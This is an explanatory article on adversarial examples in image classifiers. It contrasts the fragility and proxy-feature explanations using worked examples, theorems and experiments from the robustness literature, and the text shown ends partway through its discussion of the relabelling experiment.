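# Proxy Features and Human-Relevant Features: Explaining Why Models Are Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples

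## What are adversarial examples, and why were they first blamed on fragility?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that had been labelled correctly by AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network at the time, changing the pixels by an average of about 0.65 per cent of the brightness range. The photographs looked the same as before, but AlexNet now labelled them as ostriches.

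Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. According to the fragility explanation, the network's learned function behaves erratically near its training data, and an attack exploits this without adding any valid information about the wrong class. According to the rival proxy-feature explanation, the network works as trained but relies on real patterns that predict the label and that people do not use, so an attacker can change those patterns without people noticing. The fragility explanation came first, in several versions that do not entirely agree.

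### Training and attacking with the same gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each class. It has a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it using labelled images and a loss function L, which measures how bad the output is for an image x with the correct label y. They look for parameters θ that make the average of L(θ, x, y) over the training images small. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters shows which way to adjust each one, and training repeats this adjustment many thousands of times. Because training minimizes only the average loss, failures on an extremely rare set of inputs barely affect it.

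An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels. That gradient shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The changes the attacker is allowed to make are called the perturbation set. One common choice is a "max norm" limit, which lets every pixel change by at most some amount e, for instance 8/255 of the brightness range. Another is an "L2 norm" limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker then looks for the allowed change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

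Szegedy and colleagues solved a closely related problem, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label, but their search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by exactly e in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a later standard method, takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the perturbation set after each one.

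Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation set. Any robust accuracy figure is provisional, since a better attack may lower it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard network had a clean accuracy of 95.25 per cent. Its robust accuracy was 4.49 per cent with an L2 limit of 0.25, and zero with a limit of 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in each image, moves each value by less than one per cent of its range.

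### What an explanation has to account for

High accuracy on unaltered images therefore doesn't protect a model from adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues tested networks ranging from linear classifiers of handwritten digits to AlexNet, and for every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example close to the original image. Later researchers found the same weakness in nearly every network trained in the standard way.

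The changes look like noise but affect a network differently, because their direction matters far more than their size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of only 0.058 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) to make one small network misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in that network. When they raised the noise to 1.0, the digits were barely legible, but a network still classified about half of them correctly.

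An adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others that were trained separately. This property, called transfer, is the hardest to explain. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. Examples made for a network from one half, once scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, gave a network from the other half an error rate of 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for random noise of that size. Without the scaling, the same examples raised the second network's error only to 5.9 per cent. Even so, transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples result from the accidents of one training run. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the problem to software, where different programs written in a hurry would be unlikely to contain the same bug.

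### Pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues only sketched a possible cause. They suggested that the misclassified inputs might form "pockets" so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies next to nearly every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number on the line, even though a number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational.

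Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison with rational numbers into a classifier. It labels irrational numbers by their sign and rational numbers by the opposite of their sign. It is always right on randomly drawn numbers, yet each of those numbers has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it. This shows that a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still have errors near every input. But Tanay and Griffin objected that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier.

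Researchers first suspected the many nonlinear layers of a deep network, each of which can magnify a small change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of eight AlexNet layers could magnify a change in its input, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together, these give an upper bound of about 790,000. They warned that a high upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, and conceded that it does not explain why the examples transfer between models.

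### Many small effects that add up

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued for nearly the reverse: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from a model that computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding up the results, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. Changing input i by δᵢ moves the score by wᵢδᵢ, and the largest increase available from that input is e|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by giving δᵢ the same sign as the weight. Doing this for every input at once shifts the score by

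e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or e·m·n if the weights have an average size of m. The limit e stays the same however many inputs there are, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

Suppose a classifier takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker can change each value by 1/255, each change typically moves the classifier's score by only about 0.00004, but together the changes can move it by about 5.9. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, that shift raises confidence from 50 to 99.7 per cent. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equal in size, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attack. This explains why networks can tolerate random noise but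 still fail under attack.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers favour nearly linear components because these are easier to train. If this near-linearity causes the vulnerability, an attack that treats the network as if it were linear should work, and it did. On MNIST, a one-step attack of this kind with e = 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them easy for people to read, gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4 per cent. For a logistic classifier that told 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

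The linear account may also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of the change is what matters, errors fill broad regions rather than small pockets, and two models that have learned similar weights for the same task will share those regions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving examples made for a deep network to a linear classifier. When both models erred, the linear one chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial-basis-function network, which responds only near a learned centre, did so in 54.3 per cent of the cases where it and the deep network both erred. They also pooled twelve networks to test whether individual quirks would average out, but an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1 per cent error rate.

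Tanay and Griffin disagreed. The ordinary score is also a sum of n terms, so it can grow with n as fast as the attacker's shift, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. When they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were as conspicuous as before. They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is either black or white. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its answer changes only if the right half is recolored, which changes the answer for people too. The objection is a good one, but the arithmetic is still correct. The formula gives the size of the shift an attacker can obtain. Whether that shift changes the label depends on how far the score was from the dividing line, which dimension alone does not determine. Ilyas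 and colleagues later added that classifiers built to be less linear were not more robust.

### A boundary tilted close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own proposal starts from the observation that natural images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel settings. If the data are objects on a table top, the classifier's boundary is like an upright pane of glass that divides left from right. Suppose the pane is tilted about the line where it meets the table until it lies almost flat. It still divides the table along the same line, so every object keeps its label. But the glass is now just above or just below each object, so a tiny push up or down is enough to move the object across it.

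The up-and-down direction stands for any direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting the boundary along such a direction changes few labels. If the variance there is a millionth of the variance along the table, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the data.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training set. They trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s while varying the regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. With strong regularisation, the boundary came within about 4 degrees of the one that compares an image with the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle grew to about 83 degrees and the classifier made more errors on new digits. The changes needed to fool it also became smaller and looked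 like fine-grained speckle, much like the changes that fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin guessed that deep networks have the same problem and that the right regularisation might fix it. They had little direct evidence for this. Their penalty helped only when they applied it to raw pixels, and they admitted that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) developed the same picture in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stressing that the more directions lead off the sheet, the more places there are to build an adversarial example. The workshop paper *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated as it learns, works by removing the tilt.

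### The geometry of many dimensions

If adversarial examples lie off the sheet of natural data, an attack confined to the sheet should fail. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task where they knew exactly where the data lay. The two classes were points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that could only move along the sphere still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they could find was 0.18, whereas no two points in a random sample of 10,000 were closer together than 1.25.

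Gilmer and colleagues traced this to a property of high-dimensional spheres. Nearly all of such a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. If a model's errors cover one per cent of the surface, they are farthest from the other points on average when they form a single round cap. In 500 dimensions even that cap reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are. The average distance to an error therefore cannot exceed roughly z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the point on the standard normal curve that leaves the model's error rate in the tail. For one per cent errors and n = 500, this limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000. The limit holds for every model, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it.

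The same study shows that a model's average loss can fall even as it starts making errors. The researchers set a simpler model's parameters to a perfect solution, with no errors anywhere on either sphere, and kept training it. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that real images are different. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of MNIST and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So on MNIST, geometry would allow a model with a similar error rate to be far more robust than the ones people train.

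The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists other explanations proposed in these years. In one, adversarial examples result from networks' inherent uncertainty about their predictions. In another, training images stop influencing the decision boundary once the network classifies them correctly, so the boundary stays close to them.

### How far these accounts belong together

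Ilyas and colleagues described earlier work as treating adversarial examples as aberrations, products of either high-dimensional space or statistical flukes in the training data. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) similarly separates accounts that treat perturbations as artifacts from the later claim that they are features a model can learn. If attacks exploit a flaw unrelated to how the model classifies ordinary images correctly, as the aberration view implies, engineers can pursue robustness separately from accuracy, for example with better regularisation or by cleaning up inputs before they reach the model.

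The description fits the pockets and the tilting that comes from overfitting, but it fits the other cases less well. On the linear account, an attack pushes along the same weights that the model uses to classify ordinary images, and it transfers because different models learn similar weights from similar data. This makes an adversarial example more than a fluke. Tanay and Griffin distinguish a class of adversarial examples that come with improved accuracy, since the most accurate linear boundary is often somewhat tilted. On the spheres, robustness and accuracy cannot be separated in the way the grouping suggests, because the only way to make a model more robust is to lower its error rate.

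Doubts about the fragility explanation are also older than the grouping implies. A Carnegie Mellon reading group discussed the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in November 2014, a month before the linear account appeared. The presenter's slides, later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, include the speculation that people and networks use very different features to perceive images, and that a network that misreads an altered image is doing what its designers built it to do.

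## How does the proxy-feature explanation differ from the fragility explanation?

Building on the idea that people and networks use different features, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that models are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that predict the label even in new images. Training rewards a model only for accuracy. People naturally recognise a cat by its ears or tail, but if a faint pattern of pixels also predicts "cat", the model will learn to use that too. An attacker who can make only small changes cannot redraw the ears, but can overwrite the faint pattern with one that usually goes with dogs. The model then labels the image "dog" because it learned to associate that pattern with dogs.

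On the fragility explanation, by contrast, the attacker adds nothing that would help any other classifier recognise a dog. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to their critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why the difference matters. If adversarial examples come only from flaws such as overfitting, better models will eventually be free of them. If they also come from useful patterns, fixing the flaws won't be enough, and developers will have to control which patterns a model learns.

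### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. They take the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and rescale every feature so that its average is zero and its average square is one. The usefulness of a feature is then

E[ y · f(x) ],

where E means the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature's sign matches the label, so a feature is useful if this average is above zero. If the average is negative, reversing the feature's sign makes it useful.

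To find out whether a feature is robust, they let an attacker change each input before taking the average:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ].

Here δ is any change in the perturbation set, and the attacker picks the one that pushes the feature furthest from the true label. If the average is still above zero under this attack, the feature is robustly useful. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on clean data, but the attacker can make it negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

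A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts from the sign of the total. The simplest loss is the average of −y times that total, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss falls whenever the classifier gives weight to a useful feature, and it doesn't account for how an attack could change that feature. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of the input can produce, so relying on non-robust features increases the loss.

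Robustness in this sense depends on the attacker's limit, so a feature that remains predictive under a change of 2/255 per pixel may not remain so under a change of 8/255. Human perception enters the definitions only through the choice of perturbation set, which researchers usually keep small enough that people don't notice the changes.

### A worked example

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) designed an artificial task where all of this can be calculated exactly. Suppose each input contains one coarse cue, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and 400 faint measurements. Each measurement varies independently around an average of 0.15 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. One measurement alone is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 56 per cent of the time.

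The optimal classifier weighs each piece of evidence by how much more likely it is under one label than under the other. The cue is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so it contributes ln 9, or about 2.20, in whichever direction it points. A measurement x contributes 2 × 0.15 × x. If S is the sum of all 400 measurements, the total score is

0.3 × S + 2.20 × cue,

and the classifier answers +1 if the score is positive.

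Take an input whose true label is +1 (the other case is a mirror image). The sum S has an average of 400 × 0.15 = 60 and a standard deviation of √400 = 20. If the cue is right, the classifier makes a mistake only when S falls below −2.20/0.3, or about −7.3. That is 3.37 standard deviations below the average, which happens 0.038 per cent of the time. If the cue is wrong, S only has to fall below +7.3, which is 2.63 standard deviations below the average and happens 0.42 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is

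0.9 × 0.038% + 0.1 × 0.42% ≈ 0.08%,

so the classifier is about 99.92 per cent accurate.

Now an attacker shifts every input by 0.3 against the label. The sum S drops by 400 × 0.3 = 120, so its average goes from 60 to −60. The cue moves from 1 to 0.7, or from −1 to −1.3, which leaves its sign unchanged. Assume the classifier reads only that sign. When the cue is right, the classifier now gives the correct answer only if S rises above −7.3, which is 2.63 standard deviations above the new average. When the cue is wrong, S has to rise above +7.3, or 3.37 standard deviations. The accuracy under attack is therefore

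0.9 × 0.42% + 0.1 × 0.038% ≈ 0.38%.

If the classifier uses the cue's shifted value rather than its sign, the result is 0.28 per cent. A classifier that ignores the measurements and uses only the cue's sign scores 90 per cent with or without the attack.

The formal definitions lead to the same conclusion. The usefulness scores in this table come from the two averages defined above, with an attacker's limit of 0.3 per input.

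| What the classifier uses | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faint measurement | 0.15 | −0.15 | 56% | 44% |
| The sum of all 400 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The coarse cue | 0.80 | 0.50 | 90% | 90% |

The sum is more useful than the cue on clean data, so a training procedure that looks only at accuracy will prefer it.

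The attack makes the measurements resemble those of the other class. Subtracting 0.3 from a measurement that averages +0.15 lowers its average to −0.15, which gives it exactly the same distribution as when the true label is −1. Someone who saw only the 400 measurements could not tell an attacked +1 from an ordinary −1, even though each measurement has moved by less than a third of its normal spread.

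This also limits how accurate any classifier can be under attack. An attacked +1 input with a correct cue has a cue of +1 and measurements typical of −1. Ordinary inputs with the label −1 look the same when their cue is wrong, so a classifier that gets the attacked input right must get those ordinary inputs wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the cue is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate on clean data is r, its accuracy under such an attack is at most r × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on clean data can't exceed 9 per cent under attack, and one that is 95 per cent accurate can't exceed 45 per cent. For the optimal classifier, the limit is about 0.69 per cent and the actual accuracy is 0.38 per cent.

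Even the best possible classifier for ordinary inputs is vulnerable. More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the classifier knows the true probabilities.

### The same symptom from a different cause

Adding one input to the example shows what fragility would look like. Suppose this input is unrelated to the label and barely varies, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, but by some accident of training the classifier gives it a weight of 1,000. On clean data, the input typically moves the score by about 1, while the rest of the score averages about 20, so accuracy falls only from 99.92 to 99.91 per cent. But an attacker who shifts this input by 0.3 moves the score by 300 and can produce any answer.

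Engstrom and colleagues use a similar simplified example to describe a world where adversarial examples are only flaws. In both cases, a highly accurate classifier fails after a tiny change. However, the extra input in their example carries no information about the label, so a second classifier that learned from the attacked inputs would pick up a rule that doesn't work on ordinary ones. A separate training run would not be expected to give the extra input the same weight, or even a weight of the same sign. Setting that weight to zero fixes the weakness and makes the classifier slightly more accurate. To protect the classifier against shifts in the 400 measurements, by contrast, its designer would have to give up most of what those measurements contribute and accept an accuracy of around 90 per cent.

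Both explanations can apply to the same model. Engstrom and colleagues claim that useful non-robust features exist and that standard attack methods exploit them. They state that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them.

### Problems with the definition

The formal definition is broader than the idea behind it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows this with linear features, which are weighted sums of the inputs. Their usefulness under attack equals their ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. The penalty is the attacker's limit multiplied by the largest shift in the feature that one unit of change can cause. For the sum of the 400 measurements, the usefulness is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.3 × 400/63.2, or 1.90, which gives the −0.95 in the table. Dividing by 63.2 rescales the sum to an average square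 of one.

The formula makes it easy to build a misleading example. Suppose the coarse cue, which is useful and robust, is added to 100 times the extra input from the fragile classifier, which is useless and non-robust. The mixture still has a usefulness of about 0.80, but under attack this drops to about −29. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though its only non-robust component is useless. Goh called this contamination a flaw in the definition and said that finding a concise definition that excludes it was still an open problem.

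Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on all the data but changes abruptly at nearby points. That function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features in the formal sense. Whether a model would learn such a function depends on the kind of model, which the definition doesn't take into account.

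Both objections are correct, so proving that useful non-robust features exist would do little to explain why real networks fail. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework does not quite capture the intuitive notion of such features, and they rely on experiments for the rest. They trained new models on attacked images labeled with the attack's target class. They argue that if the only non-robust features were contaminated ones, these models would have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary images.

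Goh also looked for non-robust features in real photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He broke the images down into their main directions of variation and measured how useful and how robust each one was. The fine-grained directions were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. He obtained such a feature only by adding up many weak, fragile directions, each with the sign that matched its correlation with the label. The 400 measurements in the artificial task work the same way. The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues similarly explains how an attacker's many small changes accumulate. The proxy-feature explanation adds that evidence accumulates in the same way, which is why training puts weight on all those small effects.

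### Two ways of measuring distance

The artificial task makes its features robust or non-robust by design. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a second task in which the difference follows from the shape of the data. The two classes are bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with the same shape, centred on opposite points, μ and −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. The classifier estimates μ and Σ from the data, then chooses the class that makes an input x more probable, which is given by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the measurements are independent, the classifier weights each one by its average in the class centred on μ, divided by its variance.

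Suppose one measurement averages plus or minus 1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages plus or minus 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1/0.0004 = 250. These weights are right for accuracy, because the class averages are ten standard deviations apart on the second measurement and two apart on the first. But an attacker who lowers the second measurement by 0.2 reduces a typical positive-class score from 26 to -24.

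The classifier and the attacker in effect measure the size of a change differently. The classifier measures it relative to the spread of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), so a change of 0.2 in the second measurement is enormous. An attacker with an L2 limit uses ordinary Euclidean distance, by which a change of 0.2 is the same size in any direction. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is small in Euclidean distance but large in Mahalanobis distance, which is the useful measure for classifying the data.

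The first of three theorems makes this exact. For convenience, the attacker here pays a cost C for the size of the change instead of facing a fixed limit. The attack then raises the average loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Put more simply, a direction in which the data have variance s adds (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1 to the loss, and this grows without limit as s shrinks towards 1/C. With C = 2, two directions of variance 1 each add 3, for a total of 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, the total is about 36, nearly all of it from the narrow direction. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the cloud is equally wide in every direction, so that the two rulers agree up to a change of scale.

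The second theorem describes what robust training learns in this task. It estimates the same centre μ, but replaces the covariance with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's limit increases. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix makes the classifier treat every direction as wider than it is, and this affects the narrow directions most. As an illustration, let λ be 10 in the example with two measurements. The variance the classifier assumes for the first measurement rises from 1 to about 1.19, and for the second from 0.0004 to about 0.11. The weights change from 1 and 250 to about 0.84 and 0.94. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 no longer changes the answer for a typical input. However, clean accuracy drops from almost 100 per cent to about 87, because the classifier now makes little use of its best evidence.

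According to the third theorem, the robust classifier's gradient can line up better, in the worst case, with the line between the two class centres. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from 84 degrees to about 42. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this is why the gradients of robust image models look more meaningful to people.

The standard classifier's boundary resembles the tilted boundary of Tanay and Griffin, since it also leans towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. They mainly blamed overfitting for the tilt. In the two-cloud task, the narrow direction separates the classes, so the boundary would tilt even with unlimited data. But the theorems cover only one simple kind of classifier, and they don't show how much of the tilt in a deep network comes from useful directions.

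This also doesn't mean that robustness always reduces accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe very similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training still finds an accurate but vulnerable classifier, because its loss doesn't favor the robust one.

### Robust features and human-relevant features

Neither task depends on which measurements people would use. Whether a feature survives an attack is a separate question from whether people use it to decide what an image shows. Discussions of adversarial examples often merge the two questions because the answer to one often implies the answer to the other. If an attack changes an image in ways that people can't see, every feature people rely on must stay roughly the same, so any feature that the attack reverses must be a proxy. But not every proxy can be reversed this way. Many are plainly visible,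 and no small change to the pixels will remove them.

| | Human-relevant: people use it to decide | Proxy: it predicts the label, but people do not decide by it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust to small changes** | The outline of a cow; the shape of an ear | Grass behind a cow; a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray; often, the texture of an animal's skin |
| **Non-robust to small changes** | A hairline fracture so faint that a change of 8/255 per pixel could hide it | A pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels |

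An attacker who hides the fracture would fool a radiologist as well as a model, so the altered image would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense. This unusual case shows that the limit on the attacker's changes only roughly matches what people can see.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples from the top right of the table. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails when conditions change. Some networks recognise cows well on grassland but fail when a cow stands on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

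In a small demonstration from the same paper, a simple network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer indicated the class. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance. Both rules fit the training images equally well, so nothing in the images indicated which one the designers wanted.

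Position is a robust proxy in this task, since nobody can move a star across an image by changing each pixel slightly. A model might therefore withstand every attack within a small perturbation set and still misclassify a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. On this view, both failures arise because models learn whatever predicts the label, but they involve different features and require different tests.

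### The dispute over texture

Texture is the best-known candidate for a robust proxy in image recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

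They traced this preference to the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full ResNet-50, so small local patterns are highly predictive. The researchers then replaced the texture of every training image with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The restricted network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0 per cent on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81 per cent of the conflicting cases. The same architecture can therefore learn to use either texture or shape, depending on which is predictive in the training data.

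Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed the conclusion. They pointed out that the conflicting images had texture all over the background, which strengthened the texture signal. People also answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, the test shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, but the network may still depend on the other cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. With texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

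However, the two treatments were not equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They used a fixed set of simple image statistics to estimate how much harder each treatment made it to tell the classes apart, and compared treatments with similar estimated effects. In these comparisons, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the shapes, which again suggests that texture matters more.

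This doesn't settle the dispute. The researchers had also replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion, so the matching wasn't the only change. Blurring can also remove shape along with texture, and one of their two measures of shape fell to 0.57 of its original value. The evidence supports the narrower claim that standard CNNs get much of their accuracy from local patterns of some kind and give less weight than people do to an object's overall shape.

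Texture is also an imperfect example of a proxy, because people can use it too. In the 2018 experiments, they recognised nearly all the images that showed only a texture, though they don't go by texture when the shape disagrees. Whether texture is robust depends on how a model measures it. Elephant skin still looks like elephant skin after a change of 8/255 per pixel, but a model may detect it by adding up many tiny differences in brightness, and an attacker could reverse that sum without altering the skin's appearance. Two models that respond to the same visible texture can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them.

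### Where the predictions differ

It follows directly from the proxy-feature explanation that adversarial examples made for one model should also fool others. Tsipras and colleagues note that any classifier trained on their artificial task will rely on the same faint measurements, so shifting those measurements will fool all of them. The fragility explanation is harder to test this way, because adversarial examples should transfer between models if the errors come from the models' linearity, but not if they occur in random pockets.

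If vulnerability comes from overfitting, training on more images of the same kind should reduce it. Under the proxy-feature explanation, more images would not fix the problem, because the faint patterns would be just as predictive in a larger collection. Robust training may still need more images than ordinary training, since Ilyas and colleagues reason that discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each image. Changing the images so that the faint patterns no longer predict the label would be a better test than adding more images.

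The overfitting version of the fragility explanation predicts that making a model robust should not reduce its accuracy and might even improve it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training did improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added more images the benefit faded, and eventually the adversarially trained models were less accurate than the ordinary ones. They saw the same conflict in linear classifiers of MNIST digits, which became more accurate but less robust when allowed to use more of the weakly predictive pixels. This supports the proxy-feature explanation for large datasets, though overfitting could still be a factor in small ones. The evidence is weaker than the artificial task might suggest, since a loss of accuracy could also mean that adversarial training is a poor way of finding robust models.

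| | Fragility explanation | Proxy-feature explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Information in the perturbation** | None about the wrong class. A new model that learns from perturbations alone should fail on ordinary images. | Real evidence for the wrong class. A new model should be able to learn from it and classify ordinary images. |
| **Transfer** | Little if the errors are accidents of one training run; more if models share nearly linear weights. | Common, because models trained on similar data learn the same predictive patterns. |
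| **Changing the data** | More of the same data should reduce vulnerability if overfitting is the cause. | More of the same data is not enough. Removing non-robust features from the images should make ordinary training produce more robust models. |
| **Cost of robustness in accuracy** | None in principle; fixing the flaw may even improve accuracy. | Often a loss, because the model gives up useful evidence. No loss if the robust features are sufficient by themselves. |

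## What shows that adversarial perturbations carry real signal?

If an attack adds real evidence for the wrong class, a new model should learn that class from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a model on images that nearly all look mislabelled to people, then measuring how well it classified ordinary images. This relabelling experiment is the main evidence for the proxy-feature explanation, though several critics have proposed other interpretations of it.

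### Training on mislabelled images

The experiment starts with a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For every training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to look for a change of L2 length at most 0.5 that would make the network predict that class. They then replaced the image's real label with the target class. For example, a cat image that the network now classified as a dog was labeled "dog", although it still looked like a cat to people. Finally, they trained a new network on the altered images, using standard training, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

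They chose the targets in two ways. Random targets were equally likely to be any of the ten classes. Fixed targets were always the next class on the dataset's list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
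|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

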